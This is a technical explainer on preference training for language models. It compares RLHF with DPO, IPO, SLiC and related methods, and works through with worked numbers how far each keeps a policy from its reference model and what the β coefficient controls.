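# Preference training without a reward model, and whether it controls how far a language model departs from its reference

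## Training from preferences, and why departure from the reference is limited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it late in training, when the model already writes fluent text, to shape its tone, its helpfulness and what it refuses. In the classic form, developers first fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

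Direct alignment methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these methods, DPO, as a simpler way to reach the same goal as RLHF. These methods also drop the step in which RLHF measures how far the model drifts from its reference, and it is much less obvious that they still control that drift.

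### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy, π, and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. Preference training usually starts from a model that has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in training InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

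A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. People compare responses more reliably than they grade them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labelers struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Even comparisons are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a model of preferences has to be probabilistic.

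The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a labeler preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the labeler picks A with probability σ(1), or about 73%. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%. Only the gap counts: rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so comparisons can never pin down the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt.

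The reward model is typically the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score r. Training minimizes −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. When the two scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scored higher and 1.31 if the rejected one did. The trained model is a useful but imperfect substitute for human judgment. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training set about 70% of the time.

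### The RLHF objective

RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts x and the responses y that the policy produces. The second term penalizes the policy for its distance from the reference, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, while a smaller β lets it move further away to increase the reward.

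The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is asymmetric, which matters here. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference produces A and B about equally often and C almost never. One trained policy stops producing B, and another starts producing C regularly.

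| | A | B | C | Reverse KL(π‖π_ref) | Forward KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that abandons B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Policy that takes up C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The reverse KL in the second row is 0.98 · log(0.98/0.50) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.49) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.01), which comes to 0.66 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.62. Reverse KL, which RLHF penalizes, weights each response by how often the trained policy gives it. Dropping B therefore raises it only a little, while making a rare response common raises it a lot. Forward KL weights each response by how often the reference gives it, which reverses the ranking of the two policies.

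The reverse KL is easy to compute exactly when there are only three possible responses. But GPT-2, with its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has roughly 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that exact computation is infeasible, so practical algorithms estimate the reverse KL from samples. They sample responses from the current policy, compute log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for each, and average the results.

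The samples have to come from the current policy, because reverse KL is an average over that policy's own responses. Averaging log π_ref − log π over the reference's responses gives the forward KL instead. Reweighting samples from another policy can in principle recover the reverse KL, but for long responses the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes very noisy. Reweighting also can't account for responses that are missing from the sample. In the example above, a batch of 50 responses from the reference contains no C about 60% of the time, even though the second policy gives C half the time.

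Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most early RLHF work, repeats this sampling throughout training. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts β times the log-ratio of π to π_ref from each score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the score is given at the end of the response and the KL penalty is applied at each token. PPO then raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers it for those that did worse. Each update is small, and the updated policy writes the next batch of responses.

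Even with fresh samples, the penalty is easy to get wrong. Shah and colleagues examined the effect of putting the same log-ratio directly into the training loss and differentiating it with the samples held fixed. The resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty does not systematically pull the policy toward the reference, and several of their runs became unstable. The pull comes from changing which responses the policy produces, and holding the samples fixed leaves this out of the gradient. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF does, gives the correct gradient on average.

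### Why the departure needs a limit

Developers accept this loss of reward for three reasons. Ouyang and colleagues gave one of them for InstructGPT's penalty: the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, most of them written by the supervised model, so its scores far from that range are extrapolation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and reinforcement learning will then lengthen answers well past the point where it helps.

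Limiting departure from the reference is also meant to preserve variety. A policy maximizes expected reward alone by always giving the top-scoring response to each prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues list preventing this collapse among the purposes of the KL penalty. In an analysis of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. With one, some diversity survived if the base model was already capable, but training accuracy was lower. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when the penalty is weak (low β), even the optimal policy tends to concentrate on few responses, whichever direction of KL the developer chooses.

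The last reason for limiting departure is to preserve the model's earlier abilities, and here the evidence is more mixed. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and found that the loss of old skills tracked the KL divergence from the base model. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models. However, they measured the forward KL, and their reinforcement learning runs had no explicit penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 and cases where a larger divergence did not bring more forgetting.

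Ouyang and colleagues directly tested the KL penalty as a remedy for forgetting in InstructGPT. PPO training had lowered scores on the reading-comprehension benchmarks SQuAD and DROP. Raising the penalty coefficient β reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored those scores. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better. So a small KL probably does go with less forgetting, but raising β looks like an inefficient way to reduce forgetting.

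### Overoptimization and the reward-KL frontier

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when a policy moves too far from its reference. Human labels for every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

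As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. This decline in true quality while the training objective still improves is called overoptimization. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself, because under simple assumptions it only shrinks the gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data, which are the first of the reasons for a penalty. Their setup leaves out another problem, the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

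The distance a model can usefully move from its reference grows only slowly with the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model reward optimization as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards are normally distributed. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed a constant times √min{K, log M}, up to small corrections, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the reference adds risk without benefit. Ten times as much preference data raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

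In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold reward grew with M about as the formula predicts. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection and reweighted sampled responses but did not train a policy, so it is still a guess that the result applies to PPO or DPO.

Reward trades off against departure from the reference, so a single reward figure is of little use for judging a training method. Researchers plot reward against KL divergence from the reference, with one point for each run or checkpoint. The upper edge of these points is the reward-KL frontier, the highest reward the method reaches at each KL divergence. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes comparing methods at a fixed KL as common practice. A method whose frontier lies above another's gets more reward for the same departure.

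Ziegler and colleagues drew an early version of this frontier in 2019, for a small model and a known reward for positive sentiment. Because they knew the reward, they could estimate the best possible frontier. PPO fell clearly short of it after 2 million training samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

A plot with proxy reward on the vertical axis does not show overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not change the gold reward frontier. In their runs the penalty acted much like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

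The horizontal axis, KL divergence from the reference, is also not a neutral basis for comparing methods. Picking the best of 1,000 responses produces a KL of only about 6 nats, while PPO needs far more for a comparable improvement. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting quality, and small, targeted changes can alter its behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how hard different algorithms have optimized. A frontier still shows how much each method improves at a given KL, but methods with equal KL need not have the same risk of overoptimization.

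Despite these faults, an RLHF developer can measure divergence during training. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments, they therefore set a target KL and had the algorithm raise β when the measured divergence was above the target and lower β when the divergence was below the target. This works because PPO generates new responses from the current policy at every step.

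Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. Its loss includes both β and π_ref, but training never samples responses from the policy, so nothing in the procedure measures the reverse KL or penalizes it directly. What keeps the policy close to the reference?

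## How DPO removes the reward model, and what the equivalence with RLHF assumes

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, which has an exact solution when the reward is known. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for that solution into a training loss. Under certain conditions, the policy that minimizes this loss also optimizes the RLHF objective, so it balances reward against KL divergence from the reference. If DPO keeps a policy close to the reference, it is because of this balance, so the control depends on how well those conditions hold.

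### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt x and suppose for now that the reward is known. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so the whole RLHF objective is one average over responses y drawn from π:

E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing

E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the quantity in the denominator, which is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β). The denominator doesn't sum to 1, though, so it isn't a probability distribution. Its sum over all responses is

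Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a distribution. The objective then equals a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on π. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is smallest when π equals the normalized denominator. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, goes through the same steps line by line. The best policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

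Here is the formula at work with β = 1, for a prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.24 | −0.72 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.28 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.05, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. C has by far the highest reward, so its probability rises about tenfold, but only from 1% to about 10%.

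For a real language model, Z(x) is as infeasible to compute as the exact KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

In the table, the last column is the reward minus 0.72, which is log Z. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β · log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, this leaves

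P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β · [log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]).

The quantity in square brackets is the log-ratio gap. For a policy in training, it measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. DPO puts the trainable policy π in place of π* and minimizes, averaged over the preference pairs,

L = −log σ(β · log-ratio gap).

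This is the loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference. The reference is frozen, so its two values never change.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, tying the reward to a policy does not limit which rewards DPO can learn. Any reward function can be written as an implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt, and that constant affects neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. In the table, the rewards 1, 0 and 3 and the implicit rewards 0.28, −0.72 and 2.28 describe the same preferences. The proof covers what a policy can represent, but it does not establish that training on a given dataset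 leads to the right policy.

### What an update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β · w · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)], with w = σ(−β · log-ratio gap).

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight w is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response would be preferred. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every gap is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. When β times the gap reaches 2, the weight falls to 0.12. If training on other pairs pushes β times the gap to −2, the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times as large as at 2.

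Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, a simpler loss that raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones could make the language model degenerate. The reference enters the gradient only through this weight, and only through the two responses in the pair. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy during training.

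### What "the same optimum" requires

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimizing the same objective as existing RLHF methods. Their derivation supports only the narrower claim that the two methods share an optimum under certain assumptions about the preferences, the model, the data and the training.

One assumption is that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Under this model, no set of rewards can reproduce that cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so the optimal policy is the reference. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model would have the same optimal policy. Violating this assumption therefore doesn't by itself make the two methods differ, but their shared optimum may not be what people want.

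The model also has to be able to represent π*. The derivation allows π to be any distribution, but a neural network of limited size can represent only some of them. If π* isn't one of these, RLHF optimizes for the representable policy with the lowest KL divergence to π*, while DPO optimizes for the one that best fits the labels, and the two policies can differ.

The comparisons for a prompt have to link every response into one connected network. Suppose the data for the three-response example compare only A and B. The loss then fixes the ratio between their probabilities at about 2.8 to 1, but it doesn't depend on how much probability goes to C. With that ratio, a policy that never gives C has the same loss as one that gives it 90% of the time. Even if every response appears in some comparison, there can be a similar gap. If people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the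 two pairs, the data don't determine how much probability each pair should get.

Real datasets fall far short of this. The Anthropic dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used have one pair of responses per dialogue, out of a vast number of possible ones. For the rest, the method depends on the network generalizing from one prompt and response to others. In the pipeline they describe, the pairs are sampled from the reference policy, so the comparisons at least cover responses the reference is likely to produce. But the dialogue responses came from an unknown model, so they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the model that produced the data.

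The equivalence also requires enough labels to estimate preference probabilities. If the true reward difference is 1, about 73% of labelers would choose the better response. A hundred labels for that pair would estimate this figure to within about 4 percentage points. A single label gives an estimate of 100% or 0%, and for such a pair considered on its own, the loss keeps falling however large the reward difference becomes.

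Finally, the equivalence assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss. In practice, developers run gradient descent for a limited number of steps, and the resulting policy depends on the learning rate and on when they stop. Lambert describes DPO as stepping directly to the solution that the dataset and β imply, which is a fair description of the loss's target, but a real training run may stop short of it.

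A policy whose loss is very close to the minimum can still be far from π*, because the loss is an average over the training pairs. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, so that with unlimited data DPO should leave the reference unchanged. Suppose also that the implicit reward is correct except on a small group of odd responses, which it overrates by 10. This group makes up 1 in 10,000 responses, both in the reference's output and in the training pairs. With β = 1, the error raises the average loss by less than 0.001. But the policy with that implicit reward multiplies the group's probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to all other responses. The odd responses then make up 69% of the policy's output, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 5.7 nats.

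A small average error on the training distribution does not bound the KL divergence. Bounding it would require accuracy on every response the trained policy might give. An RLHF reward model could have the same flaw and would then lead to the same bad optimum. In practice, though, PPO would sample the odd responses as they became common, and the measured KL would rise.

### When the reference ranks a pair the wrong way

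Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition, one that fails all the time. Their argument concerns the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. The formula for π* gives

difference under π* = difference under π_ref + (reward difference)/β.

If the reference makes the rejected response much more likely than the preferred one, the reward term may be too small to reverse the order. The RLHF optimum then still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if this never happens in the data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, they found it happened for 45.5% of pairs. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference's differences between the two responses had a standard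 deviation of about 47.

To test the claim, suppose the reference's difference is −3, so it gives the better response about a twentieth of the probability of the worse one. If the reward difference and β are both 1, the RLHF optimum has a difference of −3 + 1 = −2, which violates the condition.

With unlimited data, 73% of the labels on this pair favour the better response and 27% favour the worse one. The table gives the average DPO loss over both kinds of label for several policies, next to the loss if every label favoured the better response.

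| Log-probability difference, better minus worse | Log-ratio gap | Average loss with 73% of labels for the better response | Loss with all labels for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (the reference) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 (the RLHF optimum) | 1 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.855 | 0.049 |

The average loss is lowest when the log-probability difference is −2, which is also the RLHF optimum. The two would match with other numbers too, because the slope of the average loss is proportional to σ(β · gap) minus the true preference probability. The slope is therefore zero when β times the gap equals the reward difference, however the reference ranks the responses. Raising the log-probability difference to 0, so that the two responses are equally likely, would make the loss higher than it was before training.

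Yang and colleagues' proof of the "only if" half of their theorem is flawed because it counts only labels that favour the preferred response, as in the table's last column. They take the RLHF optimum, shift probability toward the preferred response of a pair that violates the condition, and show that the DPO loss falls. But when all the labels favour that response, the loss falls for any pair, including those that the reference ranks correctly, and the reference's difference cancels out of their calculation. The same steps would therefore prove that DPO and RLHF disagree even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. They also derive an optimum for DPO that is identical to their formula for RLHF.

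The argument does show that the KL penalty in the objective DPO and RLHF share can leave a worse response more likely than a better one, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in RLHF too. In the three-response example, C's reward is higher than A's by 2, yet the optimal policy gives A nearly seven times as often. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. The probability of one exact response also reflects its length and wording, so a good answer in unusual words can be very unlikely. A policy can also get better on average without making every preferred response more likely than its rejected partner. A developer who does want the order reversed in the example above can lower β below 1/3 with either method.

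Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradients are too weak to correct a badly ranked pair. This can't be right at the start of training, when every pair's gradient has a weight of 0.5 regardless of how the reference ranks the pair. The weight shrinks as training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. With β = 0.1, a pair whose log-probability difference starts at −3 has its weight fall only to 0.43 by the time the two responses are equally likely. For a pair that starts at −47, one standard deviation below zero in their data, the weight would fall to about 0.009, so the concern is valid for the worst-ranked pairs. However, when labels appear in their true proportions, the gradients from opposing labels cancel at the RLHF optimum, so a vanishing average gradient there means that training has reached its target.

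The argument matters more with finite data, because most pairs have only one label and the last column of the table describes their loss. DPO has no finite optimum for such a pair taken alone, and it can differ from RLHF at a fixed reward difference. The one-sided label causes this, since it is equally true of pairs that the reference ranks correctly. The reference's ranking still affects which pairs end up in the right order. If training stops once every gap has grown by 2, a pair that started at +3 ends at +5 and a pair that started at −3 ends at −1, so the same amount of training leaves more of the badly ranked pairs in the wrong order.

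### Training past the reference's ranking

The case for changing the method doesn't depend on the theorem. Developers use preference training because the reference is imperfect, so they may reasonably want a policy that ranks the preferred response first even where the reference gives the other response a much higher probability. Yang and colleagues point out that the DPO loss can fall steadily while the policy still ranks many pairs in the wrong order.

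Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a larger log-probability difference in favour of the preferred response. This term becomes a margin in the loss that β times the log-ratio gap has to exceed. They show that with a large enough margin, CPO's optimal policy ranks every pair as labelled. A stricter variant makes the correct ranking an explicit constraint, but they have not tested it experimentally.

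On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, against 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which also compares answers to user instructions, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6% and DPO's was 25.1%. CPO's advantage was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. After they trained on the remaining pairs, DPO's length-adjusted win rate was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference, but it doesn't show that DPO departs from RLHF, because they didn't run RLHF from the same damaged references, and its KL penalty would also have pulled the policy toward them.

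It is also unclear which margin the experiments tested. CPO's margin contains 1/π_ref(y|x), the inverse probability of a whole response. For a 100-token response averaging 1 nat per token, this term exceeds 10^43. A margin that large would keep every pair's weight at practically 1, removing the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found necessary. The experiments presumably used a rescaled or constant margin, and Yang and colleagues describe a constant margin as the most practical form.

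CPO is designed to move the model further from the reference. Its results are win rates and benchmark scores, reported without the KL divergence at which each method reached them, so they don't show whether CPO improves the trade-off between reward and departure. They may reflect better performance at the same KL divergence, or a larger departure that happened to raise the scores.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues described the same pattern in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (February 2026), a few months before Yang and colleagues, and called it premature satisfaction. They did not claim that it breaks the equivalence. In their example, the reference's difference is −3, the policy has reached −1 and β is 1. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but the weight has fallen to 0.119. Whether that is premature depends on the true reward difference. If it is 1, the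 RLHF optimum is −2 and the policy has already overshot it. If it is 5, the optimum is +2 and the policy is still 3 below it.

Using a better reference has limited benefit. Yuan and colleagues measured three references built on Llama-3-8B, one of which they had already aligned with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference. Even that model gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of training pairs. Their fix, Hybrid-DPO, takes the reference's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and replaces this difference with zero whenever it is negative. The rest of the DPO loss is unchanged.

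With all other settings identical, this raised the share of evaluation pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the new policy beat the DPO policy in about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Yuan and colleagues also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across benchmarks, but that version also had a stronger reference and an added margin. On AlpacaEval with Llama-3 models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Removing the two additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points, so the clipping itself seems to account for a little over half of the gain.

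Clipping breaks the equivalence with RLHF. Suppose two responses are equally good, labelers choose between them at random, and the reference's log-probabilities for them differ by 3. RLHF and DPO with unlimited data would both leave that difference at 3, since changing it gains no reward. The clipped loss uses the reference only when the label agrees with it, so with β = 1 its minimum is at a difference of 1.5. The policy therefore moves away from the reference without gaining any reward. Yuan and colleagues also warn that when the reference is right and a noisy label is wrong, clipping strengthens the push toward the worse response.

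## What the β coefficient controls

In RLHF, β is the weight of the penalty on KL divergence from the reference model. In DPO, β only scales the log-ratio gap between the two responses in a preference pair. It influences how far apart training pushes those two responses, but no value of β corresponds to a particular KL divergence.

Limiting the gap is a weaker restriction than limiting the model's departure from its reference. As the example with responses A, B and C showed, fixing the ratio between two responses does not determine how likely each one is. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of DPO and of IPO, a related method described below.

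DPO's β also depends on how noisy the labelers' choices are. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that β equals RLHF's KL coefficient divided by the scale of that noise. The usual derivation sets the noise scale to 1, and preference data alone can't separate it from the KL coefficient.

### One label per pair

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that β can stop controlling how far the policy departs from its reference. If every labeler prefers response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model can match that preference only with an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy depends on this difference divided by β, which is still infinite, so the policy never produces B, however large β is.

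A small sample of labels is often unanimous, even though people seldom all prefer the same response. If 80% of labelers would choose response A over response B, three labels on the pair all agree about 52% of the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. Most rejected responses in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison, which they lose, so the data contain no evidence that anyone would choose them.

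The smallest possible case has two responses, A and B, each with probability 0.5 under the reference, and one comparison, which A wins. If p is the policy's probability for A, the log-ratio gap is log(p/(1 − p)) and the DPO loss is

log(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^β).

For β = 1 this simplifies to −log p. For any positive β, the loss keeps falling as p rises and approaches zero only as p approaches 1. In the limit, DPO training therefore produces a policy that always answers A, whether β is 0.1 or 10.

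Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this numerically using three responses, with each pair compared once and one response beating both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO's policy had converged on the winner at every β they tried. However, their policy had a separate adjustable score for each response. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so conflicting labels on similar responses can partly limit one another's effect, much as repeated labels on one pair would.

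In theory, RLHF has the same weakness, because a reward model also needs infinite reward differences to fit one-sided labels perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because its reward models underfit. Developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because they compare only DPO and IPO.

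### IPO and SLiC: losses with a stopping point

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures reward. Raising a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability itself as the reward. Because this reward stays between 0 and 1, the KL penalty still limits how far the model departs from its reference, even when the labels are unanimous.

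In the two-response example, the opponent is a random draw from A and B. A meets itself half the time, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and otherwise meets B and wins. Its overall chance is therefore 75%, and B's is 25%. The reward difference is 0.5, and the optimal gap is 0.5/β. The IPO loss for a preference pair aims directly at that gap:

(log-ratio gap − 1/(2β))².

If the gap exceeds the target, the loss rises and the gradient update reduces the gap. The table shows the probability of A that each method approaches in the two-response example. The RLHF values are for a reward model that scores A higher than B by 1.

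| β | DPO | IPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

With β = 1, the final KL divergence from the reference is 0.03 nats for the IPO policy and 0.11 nats for the RLHF policy. DPO's limiting policy is 0.69 nats away, the maximum for two equally likely responses. The maximum is much larger for real text. If the reference gives a 100-token response a log-probability of −100, a policy that always produces that response has a KL divergence of 100 nats.

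IPO creates a stopping point by changing the reward, so its optimum generally differs from RLHF's. If 73% of labelers prefer A, DPO and RLHF with unlimited labels both settle at a gap of 1/β, while IPO settles at 0.23/β. The same β therefore keeps the policy much closer to the reference under IPO.

*RainbowPO* (2024) gives the original loss for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) as max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)), plus a supervised term that rewards the policy for reproducing responses from the reference. The first term drops to zero once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by the margin δ. It contains no reference probabilities, so only the supervised term keeps the policy near the reference.

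In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) group DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC into one family of losses. Each loss applies a convex function to z, which is β times the log-ratio gap. Their version of SLiC omits the supervised term and measures the margin relative to the reference.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Gap at which a pair with one label stops |
|---|---|---|
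| DPO | log(1 + exp(−z)) | never |
| IPO, original scaling | (gap − 1/(2β))² | 1/(2β) |
| IPO, scaling in the family | (z − 1)² | 1/β |
| SLiC, relative to the reference | max(0, 1 − z) | 1/β |

The two IPO rows are the same method with β on different scales. Raheja and Pochhi also use (z − 1)², under which β = 1 has the same target as β = 0.5 in the original. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (z − 1/2)², which keeps the original target but multiplies the loss by β², making the gradients 100 times smaller at β = 0.1. A value of β for IPO is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

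Tang and colleagues also show that near the start of training, when the gaps are small, any smooth loss in the family is approximately a constant plus a term that rewards a larger average gap and a term that penalizes the average squared gap. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference. Relative to the push for a larger gap, it is half as strong in DPO as in IPO with the (z − 1)² scaling, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same restraint.

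The gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as the gradient of this squared penalty, but it averages over responses from the current policy, while DPO and IPO average over responses in the dataset. In a summarization task, Tang and colleagues found that the squared gap and the KL divergence rose together when β was large. When β was small and the policy moved far from the reference, the two were much less closely related.

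### What β does when training stops early

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe where training would end if it ran forever, but developers stop much sooner. In the two-response example, suppose DPO training stops when the loss falls to 0.01. The probability of A is then 0.61 at β = 10, 0.99 at β = 1, and within about 10^−20 of 1 at β = 0.1. All three runs would approach the same limit if they continued, but β determines how far the policy has moved from the reference when the loss reaches 0.01.

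Tang and colleagues ran training sweeps across DPO, IPO and SLiC and found that, as expected, a larger β generally went with a smaller KL divergence. β therefore works as a practical control, even though the argument about one-sided labels is correct. But the KL divergence that a given β produces also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

Kruzhilov shows that the order can even reverse. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the gap has size β · σ(−β · gap), which is β/2 at the start. A small β lets the gap grow further before the gradient fades, but it also makes every update smaller. Suppose training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some threshold τ. The gap for a pair then ends at

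(1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the threshold from the start, so the policy barely moves. The final gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that.

Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The table lists the KL divergence in nats per token and the mean gap on held-out pairs for part of the sweep.

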